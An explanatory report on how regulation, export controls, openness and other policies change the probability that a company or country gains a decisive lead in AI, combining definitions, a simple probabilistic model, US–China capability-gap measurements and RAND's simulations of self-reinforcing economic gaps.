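# How regulation, coordination and other interventions change the probability of a decisive lead in AI development

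## What a decisive lead is and how policy can change its probability

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap between the company or government with the most capable AI and its nearest follower. It is usually stated as the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present position. Most technological leads fade as others copy the leader. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article that accompanies a report of the same name from the American research organisation RAND, gives Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors as examples. A decisive lead is one so large, or growing so fast, that rivals cannot undo it before the leader is able to dominate them. Export controls on chips, limits on copying, safety rules, treaties and mergers between developers all affect whether anyone gets such a lead, even when they have another purpose.

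### What a lead consists of

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The AI company Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers get more capability from the same compute.

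Diffusion is the spread of capabilities and methods from leader to follower by any route, including published papers, staff who change employers, espionage, and reverse engineering of products. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so selling access to a leading system also gives buyers outputs they can use to train their own. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so others can run and modify it on their own machines.

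Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI. When this repeats with little human input, it is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it is starting to happen across the industry and is responsible for most of a sharp acceleration since about the summer of 2026.

There is rarely a single leader in AI, because a lead has many ingredients. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country might have the best model while another uses AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that the lead that matters is a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that America leads China by a few months in research and by several years in compute.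 The research lead is fragile because a rival could make up much of it overnight by distilling American models, stealing their weights or copying the methods behind them, but could not copy data centres in the same way.

### Two meanings of "decisive"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its advantages, technological and otherwise, are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the same definition and let the actor be a state, a company or anything else that controls a powerful enough system. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans across all cognitive work.)

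The definition concerns what an actor could do. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) distinguishes whether a project gets far enough ahead of the others from whether it then uses its position to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency for the whole world. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo adds in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that an actor with a decisive lead might be too cautious or too ethical to try to take over, or might try and fail. The probability of a decisive lead is therefore higher than the probability that somebody uses one to take over.

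RAND uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for a first-mover advantage, or head start, that stops being temporary. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026) argues that whether this happens depends on the competition as a whole. Better AI leads to wider use, which brings in experience and income, and both go back into better AI and more hardware. If these feedbacks outpace the forces that help a follower catch up, the gap in productivity and income keeps widening, and nothing the follower can feasibly do will "restore competitive balance on relevant strategic timescales".

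Bostrom's term describes how much power an actor has at a given moment, while Sytsma's describes which way the gap is moving and why. A modest gap that is widening because the lead reinforces itself can be a decisive economic advantage long before it would let anyone dominate the world. Sytsma is explicit that a decisive economic advantage implies no power to coerce and need not be permanent. He argues that a decisive strategic advantage can produce an economic one, but that an economic one can also arise without it. He leaves open whether an economic advantage would later turn into military or political dominance.

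*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense without attacking anyone, by growing until it produces nearly all of the world's output. The main reason it gives to doubt this path is diffusion, since followers can copy what the leader had to discover.

The distinction matters for policy because a credible threat of retaliation might stop a leader from using its advantage by force, yet do nothing to keep the economic gap from widening.

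### Companies and countries

Most arguments about decisive leads shift between two kinds of leader: small groups, such as companies, and major nations. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose reply Grace published alongside her summary, doubts that a small group could get so far ahead. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely. He is less sceptical about major nations, and Kokotajlo quotes him agreeing that a great power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war with ease. Kokotajlo replies that a company need not fight its government if it can capture it through lobbying and activism, which AI makes far more effective. They disagree partly about how large a company's lead must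 be before it is decisive, which depends on how well governments can resist or take over the companies inside their borders.

One policy can also move the two kinds of lead in opposite directions. If a government makes its developers share their methods with one another but guard them closely against foreigners, the leading company's margin over its domestic rivals shrinks, while the country's margin over other countries may well grow. If the government instead imposes safety rules so expensive that only the largest developer can comply comfortably, the country slows down relative to its foreign rivals, while the largest company gains on its domestic competitors. Kokotajlo lists lobbying for this sort of barrier among the ways big companies lengthen their leads.

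Competition among American companies also affects the national lead. Forethought expects these companies to sell their best systems abroad because each would lose business by holding back, and those sales spread the technology. A single dominant company could coordinate its sales much more easily.

### Mean, spread and threshold

A simple model combining these considerations has two rivals, A and B, which may be companies or countries. Let L be A's lead over B, in months, when AI research becomes largely automated; L is negative if B is ahead. The timing matters because from then on, a lead in AI is also a lead in the means of making better AI.

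Nobody can know L in advance. It depends on discoveries, thefts, failed training runs and political decisions. The model therefore treats it as uncertain, with a mean μ (the lead one should expect on average) and a spread σ (how far the actual lead might fall from that average). Each rival also has a *decisiveness threshold*, the size of lead above which its advantage becomes decisive. Call A's threshold a and B's threshold b. Then:

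P(A gets a decisive lead) = P(L > a)

P(B gets a decisive lead) = P(L < −b)

P(anyone does) = the sum of the two

If L follows a normal distribution, the first probability is Φ((μ − a)/σ) and the second is Φ((−b − μ)/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The exact shape of the distribution matters less than the three quantities a policy can change.

Slowing B, for instance by denying it chips, raises the mean, μ, which increases A's odds of a decisive lead and reduces B's. Slowing A does the reverse.

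A wider spread of possible leads usually raises both rivals' odds of a decisive lead, because it puts more probability in both tails. The exception is an actor whose expected lead is already past its threshold, since more uncertainty makes it more likely to fall short. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) discusses openness, a policy that works largely by narrowing this spread. If every developer has the same algorithms or even the same source code, one large source of difference between them disappears, so the race should be closer and any single developer should be less likely to monopolise the benefits.

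But openness would probably change the mean too. Compute and data would be the main remaining differences between developers, which favours whoever already has the chips. Bostrom also sees an opposite case, in which hardware is plentiful and only one last insight is missing. Open research would then raise the odds that a small group supplies that insight and takes control of the future.

Kokotajlo conjectures that the lead needed to be decisive, measured in calendar time, shrinks in proportion as technological progress speeds up. A lead of thirty years was perhaps not enough for much of human history but probably was enough after the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes change ten to a hundred times faster than it was then, he guesses that 0.3 to 3 years would be enough.

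He later found a flaw in the argument he had built on this, which is that the lead in time also shrinks as progress speeds up. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, though the distance between them grows. But AI developers also speed up because of public knowledge, which helps the leader and its followers at the same time. If a leader produces only a small part of total progress, its lead in months will shrink quickly as the whole field speeds up.

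Whether acceleration makes a decisive lead more likely thus depends on how much of the progress the leader makes in private and how quickly its secrets get out. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaking and spying happen at an ordinary human pace however fast the research goes. If that is right, slowing everyone equally would lengthen both the lead and the threshold for a decisive one, and would help the follower mainly by giving it more time to copy the leader.

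The threshold also has to represent the feedbacks in Sytsma's account. If they are strong enough, any head start compounds and the threshold is close to zero, but if diffusion outweighs them, no realistic lead is decisive. This translation is crude because his model follows gaps over decades and the simple model covers a single moment, but it shows that a policy aimed at the feedbacks would enter the simple model through the threshold.

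### What the effect of an intervention is

The effect of an intervention is the probability of a decisive lead if somebody imposes the policy, minus the probability if nobody does:

effect = P(decisive lead | do(policy)) − P(decisive lead | do(no policy))

The "do" distinguishes setting a condition from observing it, a distinction that *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) takes from the work of Judea Pearl and colleagues. In an example from *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013), a running sprinkler is evidence of a dry season, unless the observer turned it on.

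Comparing countries with and without a policy does not isolate the policy's effect, because the circumstances that lead a government to adopt it can also affect the odds of a decisive lead. For example, a government may restrict chip exports because it sees a rival catching up, or because it controls part of the supply chain. Either fact bears on those odds whether or not the restriction does anything.

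Comparing periods before and after a law has a similar problem, because the speed of AI research may change in the same months. No country can serve as an unaffected control group either, because a lead is relative, so an American rule also changes the position of Chinese developers. *The role of causal inference in health services research II* describes the underlying difficulty for a hospital programme, which either exists or does not, so researchers see only one of the two outcomes they want to compare. A simulation can produce both, and Sytsma runs the same trajectory with and without an intervention, but the result is only as good as the model.

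A claim about a policy's effect also needs to state what the policy is being compared with. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, which can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Similarly, a claim about "the effect of export controls" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the alternative is free trade in chips or a looser set of controls.

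Imposing a policy does not guarantee that anyone obeys it, and three further things enter the estimate.

The first is adoption. The formula gives the effect of a policy once it is in force. Campaigning for the policy has a smaller effect, equal to that figure multiplied by the increase in the policy's chance of adoption. The effect also depends on who adopts the policy. Amodei proposes *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities. His plan starts with commitments by one company, then moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and then to coordination with authoritarian governments. If only the democracies slow down, their lead over China shrinks, but the lead may hardly change if everyone slows down and keeps to it.

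How much a rule changes μ, σ or the thresholds depends on how well it is enforced. A ban on exporting AI methods does little if rivals can hack the developers. Public announcements can also help rivals. Forethought notes that OpenAI made similar systems much easier to reproduce just by announcing its o1 model and showing a graph of its performance.

Rivals' responses can also reverse a policy's intended effect. Bauschard warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as leaving it little time to act, and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics in which Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became durable. A policy expected to widen America's lead might therefore provoke a response that shrinks it and makes the outcome far more uncertain.

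An estimate of a policy's effect has to give the change in probability of a decisive lead for A and for B separately, because even a correct total can mislead. Suppose A is ahead on average, the two thresholds are equal, and a policy slows A just enough to reduce the expected lead to zero. A's probability of a decisive lead falls and B's rises. If the lead follows a bell curve, A's falls by more, because more of the probability was near A's threshold, so the total falls. Someone who fears a decisive lead by anyone would welcome that. Someone who thinks B's victory would be much worse than A's might oppose the policy because it makes B's victory more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the belief that it matters greatly who wins among the main assumptions behind racing to AGI.

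## How large AI leads are and how long they last

Estimating how a policy would change a lead requires knowing how large the lead already is and how much it varies on its own. In 2026, many estimates put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, while the top two American companies were at times within weeks of each other. The United States restricted chip exports to China throughout this period, so these figures are a baseline for estimating the effects of changing the current rules, but they do not show how the race would have gone without those rules.

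### From test scores to months

The usual way to measure a lead is to take the follower's best model, find an older model from the leader that did about equally well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. It can be much longer than the backward-looking gap if the leader has just released a much better model.

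A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, is poor for comparing models over time because it is usually too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this problem by combining nearly 40 benchmarks. The index uses a statistical method from exam design, in which each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). A computer finds the values that best predict all the scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is a convention, which Epoch fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

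Take Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 157.33. The best model at the time was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.48, so the gap was 5.15 points. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). This gives:

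gap in months = 12 × 5.15 / 14 ≈ 4.4

Release dates give a similar estimate. American models passed Kimi K3's score between 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex reached 156.22, and 5 March, when GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.55. Those dates are 5.3 and 4.4 months before Kimi K3's release. But the uncertainty is larger than this agreement suggests. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is 154.74 to 159.70, and the same division gives a lead of 2.4 to 6.6 months across that interval, even with Fable 5's score treated as exact.

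The choice of index matters as much. Using the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's gap at about 1.5 months. Short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job in many steps, make up 58% of that index. Kimi K3 is close to the American frontier in coding but well behind in advanced mathematics.

### The American lead over China

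Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Part of that range comes from how the gap is measured. The backward-looking gap drops when a Chinese developer releases a strong model, then grows by a day every day until the next one, so an estimate depends on how recently such a release happened.

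Epoch's scores also show how long each American record stood before a Chinese model equalled it, which avoids this problem. By early August 2026, Chinese developers had matched the ten records from OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026). The fastest match took 3.8 months and the slowest, for OpenAI's o3, took 9.4. The average was 6.5 months, both for the first five records and for the last five. On this index, Chinese developers kept pace with the frontier for two years without gaining on it. Three newer American records were still unmatched, so the true average may be higher.

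The American government gets similar numbers from different tests. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version of the same statistics, in which model i solves task j with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. In May 2026 CAISI judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likened the Chinese company Z.ai's June model to GPT-5.2, which came out the previous December, a gap of six months. The gap on cyber tasks was about four months.

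Other observers think America's lead over China has almost gone. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3% by October.

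These percentages conflict with the estimates in months less than they seem to, because a percentage of an index with an arbitrary zero is a poor measure of how far behind anyone is. Kimi K3's 5.15-point deficit is 3.2% of Fable 5's score. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the deficit would become 8.2%, but the models and the gap in months would be the same. Stanford's number also comes from Arena scores, which Rogelberg (2026) describes as a measure of models' relative performance. These scores reflect which of two answers users prefer, and two models can please users equally on everyday questions while differing a lot on hard ones.

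Views of the US lead over China also shifted within the year. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the belief that China lagged by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*, because the model's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

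By November, forecasts had shifted toward a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said Chinese models could lag by up to nine months and linked this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cited a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027 for much the same reasons. A nine-month lag would be well within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023, so it would not be enough to show that the new restrictions had worked.

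### First place among companies

The leading company changes far more often than the leading country. The table shows the top ECI score from GPT-4's release to early August 2026, using Epoch's scores and release dates.

| First place from | Company | Models | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
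| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | still first in early August |

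First place passed from one company to another nine times, but OpenAI was ahead for 1,020 of the 1,183 days before Fable 5 (86%), and no rival led for as long as three months. OpenAI usually stayed ahead by replacing its own top model, so individual models led for much less time than the company did. GPT-4 led for about a year and o1 for a little over three months, and Epoch AI found in July 2026 that no other model had led for longer than o1.

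Some of these changes in the lead are within the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.32 points, but the uncertainty on each score was several points. In another of Epoch's tables, which has slightly different estimates, GPT-5.5 Pro is still narrowly ahead of Fable 5, so the last change in the lead does not appear.

In early August 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.77 points, or about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Google's best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 7.9 points, or almost seven months, behind Fable 5 and scored lower than the Chinese model Kimi K3. America's lead over China then depended on two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

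### Closed and open-weight models

The gap between closed and open-weight models limits how far ahead of any rival the leading developer can be, because all its rivals can use open-weight models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The average gap was also 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year. The two figures differ because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open model to have the higher score lengthens the gap to six months.

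Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models' lag in cyber skills shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). The institute and Epoch looked at different skills over different periods, so both findings can be right. Both gaps are related to the national one, since the strongest open-weight models in these comparisons, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, are all Chinese.

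### What the measurements miss

Public tests cover only public models, and the most advanced systems are sometimes private. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, fifteen weeks before the release of Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from it. Using Anthropic's figures, scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, a level China would reach in March 2027 if the trends continue. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced the model in April, about twice the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3. Private access matters most for a lead in AI research, because a company can use a model to build the next one before anybody else can buy it. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so it is unknown how far public tests misstate the lead.

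Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that every good model scores near the maximum and the test stops separating them. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI measured 97.8% for China's GLM-5.2 and 95.0% for Mythos Preview, which on its own would suggest that China had caught up. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

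PortBench also helps to identify models that have been tuned to benchmarks. Developers can train for public benchmarks, and they choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI put the gap at eight months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of those benchmarks were not public. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its four-month figure may be too low.

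Comparing compute or spending avoids the problems with tests, but it measures inputs to AI rather than results. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. Private AI investment in America was 23 times China's in 2025, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, although Chinese state funds make the comparison unreliable.

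Compute advantages of that size do not produce equally large leads in model capability. DeepSeek's V4 Pro reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 eight months later. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Better methods and copying each explain some of this. A large compute lead may matter more later, when running many copies of a model becomes as important as training one.

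Leading in the use of AI is also different from having the best models, and it may matter more for a decisive economic advantage. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching AGI first than about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government. He notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, though this comparison favours China because most top American models are closed and can't be downloaded.

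### What a month of lead is worth

When AI progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months is a larger lead in capability. Epoch AI finds that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. A six-month lead equals 7 points when scores rise by 14 points a year, but only 3 points when they rise by 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning.

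The effect is clearer in the work of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, which means that they double about every 3.6 months. If both sides are on the same trend, the leader's horizon exceeds the follower's by a factor of:

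2^(lead in months / doubling time in months)

With a six-month lead, the leader's model can then do tasks 3.2 times as long as the follower's can, and with a nine-month lead, 5.7 times as long. When the leader's model can do tasks that take a person 24 hours, the model of a follower six months behind can do tasks that take about seven and a half hours. If the doubling time were seven months, a six-month lead would be a factor of only 1.8.

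The leader isn't necessarily 3.2 times as powerful. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures how much better one model is than another, because each tracks only something related to capability. Still, a follower's record of catching up in six or seven months is less reassuring than it used to be, because the leader can now do more in that time.

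## When a lead grows on its own and what can stop it

For two years Chinese developers stayed about the same distance behind American ones. That could continue, or being ahead could start to help the leader pull further ahead. Tobias Sytsma's RAND model, published in February 2026, identifies the conditions for each outcome. It tracks the gaps between two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, over 20 years in a world where AI can do any work a person can.

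### Three gaps that feed one another

Sytsma tracks a technology gap T (how much better the leader's AI is), a deployment gap D (how much more the leader uses AI across its economy) and a hardware gap H (how much more capacity it has to run AI). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 1.6 means a five-fold lead and 4.6 a hundred-fold lead. In plain notation, the gaps change each year as follows:

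change in T = φ + λT × T + β × min(D, H)

change in D = ξ + ρ × T + λD × D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

change in H = ψ + μ × Y + λH × H

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware. They last for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade.

The most important term is λT, the effect of a technology gap on itself. If λT is negative, the gap closes as the follower copies the leader; at −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. The gap grows if λT is positive, because better AI helps the leader build still better AI.

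β is learning by doing. Running AI at scale produces data and experience that improve it, but the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run, which is why the equation takes the smaller of D and H. ρ is the opposite link, from better AI to wider use. λD is always negative, because followers adopt AI too and the leader's own market eventually fills up. τ is a brake that comes on when the leader's advantage in deployment outruns its advantage in hardware.

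Y is the income gap, and μ is the rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware. λH is negative because rivals also build data centres and chip factories. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, Y is T + D. If investment responds slowly, 30% of Y depends on a gap in ordinary capital that builds up over years, so the same technological lead takes longer to widen the income gap.

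### Which leads close and which widen

After the head start fades, only the feedbacks matter. With plentiful hardware, T and D form a closed loop, and both gaps shrink to zero if two conditions hold:

λT + λD < 0

β × ρ < λT × λD

The second condition compares the strength of the loop between deployment and technology (left side) with the strength of the follower's catch-up (right side).

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" case, λT and λD are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The loop's strength is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, far below 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the gaps close. Solving the two equations gives the gaps a half-life of about four years.

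In his development flywheel, λT and λD are −0.2, and β and ρ are 0.9. The gaps widen because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is far above 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The follower copies technology almost as quickly as in the other case, but the leader learns from deployment faster than the follower can copy. The logarithm of the gap doubles about once a year, so a leader 10% ahead would be 21% ahead after one year, 46% after two and 114% after three.

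That pace needs hardware to keep up. When the leader runs short, it can learn only as fast as it adds capacity, and the second condition becomes:

β × μ < λT × (λH + μ)

The flywheel fails this test too, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is more than 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. But the doubling time is about four and a half years instead of one. The leader spends its extra income on hardware faster than the follower can match, which Sytsma calls a hardware moat.

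A hardware shortage can also close a gap that would otherwise widen. In his "stable gap" case, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, μ is 0.05 and every λ is −0.15. With plentiful hardware the gap would widen (0.08 > 0.0225). With a shortage it closes (0.010 < 0.015), but it takes about 30 years to halve, so the lead would look permanent to people at the time.

If λT is positive, no gap ever closes. Because λD is negative, the right side of the original condition is then negative, and no loop between technology and deployment can be weak enough to satisfy it.

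### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, 500 for each combination of head start and investment speed. He counted a run as convergent if its feedbacks would eventually close the gap. Among the rest, he identified those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the blocs start with equal incomes, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

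| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
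| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About 20% of runs converge regardless of how long the head start is. A longer head start gives the feedbacks a larger initial gap to act on, but doesn't change whether they widen or narrow it. Slow investment delays extreme outcomes, but also does little to increase the share of runs that converge.

The middle group of runs is less alarming than the label "decisive economic advantage" suggests. Sytsma uses that label because the gap is self-reinforcing, but after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30% richer than the follower, so a follower might have decades to respond.

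Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λT. Another 80 came from the hardware moat and only two from the flywheel alone, because a leader whose deployment grows that quickly soon runs short of hardware. Sytsma gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress, though some runs took as little as three years, and about 14.5 years without it.

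### Intervening at a five-fold gap

Sytsma then took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, paused each when the leader's income passed five times the follower's, and let the follower adopt a policy that stayed in force for the rest of the 20 years.

Full-stack denial represents a package that restricts the leader's advanced compute and limits its ability to turn income into more hardware. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by a fifth, raises the hardware brake τ by 40%, and lowers λT by 0.04 and λH by 0.02. Ecosystem containment represents measures that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, such as procurement bans and trusted-vendor rules. At medium strength, it cuts β by a tenth and ρ by a fifth, and lowers λD by 0.02. For both policies, the weak version's changes are half as large as the medium version's, and the strong version's are 1.5 times as large.

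| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap averted, with self-reinforcing AI progress | 100-fold gap averted, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

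When progress was self-reinforcing, policies that failed to prevent a 100-fold gap also did little to delay it. Strong denial delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average in these runs, compared with 6.9 years in the other runs. Containment hardly delayed it, because containment acts on markets and deployment, while the gap grows in the laboratory.

These percentages depend heavily on how strong Sytsma assumes the policies are. Strong denial lowers λT by 0.06, but positive values of λT run up to 0.50. The policy can therefore turn a self-reinforcing technology gap into a fading one only if λT starts below 0.06, which is 12% of the positive range. The equivalent figures for medium and weak denial are 8% and 4%. The simulated success rates of 11.5%, 6.2% and 3.0% are close to these but don't match exactly, because runs that reach a 100-fold gap tend to have higher values of λT, and some of the averted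 ones may only be delayed. Much of the apparent weakness of denial still comes from an assumption about the size of its effect, which Sytsma did not derive from any actual policy. By the same calculation, a measure that lowered λT by 0.30 could reverse the gap's growth across 60% of the positive range.

The 92.8% figure is uncertain because it comes from only about 80 runs. Also, the follower carries out the denial in these experiments, whereas in 2026 the leader, the United States, restricts its main follower's access to chips. In the model, such a policy would normally help widen the gap.

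Acting earlier helps most when progress is self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial averts about 25% of 100-fold gaps if the follower starts early, and the share drops quickly as it waits. Sytsma concludes that weak early action works better than strong late action, and that a policy that works at a two-fold gap may fail at a five-fold or ten-fold gap. However, when progress is not self-reinforcing, strong denial works almost equally well across the earlier starting points.

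The timing result partly reflects the 20-year deadline and the 100-fold threshold. Apart from the hardware limit, the equations are linear, so a policy strong enough to close a two-fold gap would eventually close a fifty-fold gap too. Starting early leaves more room before the gap reaches 100-fold. Delay could matter more in reality than the model implies, because a follower with a fifth of the leader's income may no longer be able to restrict the leader's supplies, whereas the simulations assume its policies stay equally effective.

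### Why the shares are not forecasts

Somebody gets an overwhelming lead in 40% to 60% of the simulations, but that share depends on how often the computer drew a positive λT, so it is not an estimate of the real-world probability. Sytsma drew λT evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is positive. In five runs out of eight, therefore, AI progress was self-reinforcing by assumption and the gap was bound to widen.

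One can undo the assumption roughly. Even draws imply about 2,500 runs with a positive λT and 1,500 with a negative one. The 100-fold gap appeared in 1,942 of the former (78%) and 82 of the latter (5.5%). If p is the probability that a lead in AI technology really does feed itself, then:

P(100-fold gap) ≈ 0.78 × p + 0.055 × (1 − p)

If the probability of self-reinforcing progress, p, is 62.5%, the probability of an overwhelming lead is 51%, the model's overall average. It should fall to 24% if p is 25%, and to 13% if p is 10%. So the simulations are little help in estimating the probability of an overwhelming lead until one has decided how likely self-reinforcing progress is, which was the original disagreement.

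The other ranges also matter, and Sytsma could base some of them on past experience. The range for how fast deployment gaps close comes from the spread of smartphones, and the range for hardware gaps comes from the time it takes to build chip factories (2.5 to 6.5 years) and data centres (1.25 to 5.5 years). The range for μ corresponds to annual spending on AI infrastructure of between 0.3% of national income, roughly the present level, and 10%, a wartime effort.

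But β and ρ have no precedent, and he drew both uniformly between 0 and 1. This choice favours divergence. When λT and λD are both negative, the largest possible value of λT × λD is 0.30 × 0.36 = 0.108, and β × ρ exceeds that about 65% of the time. So if hardware were plentiful, the loop between deployment and technology would usually outweigh even the fastest catching up in his ranges.

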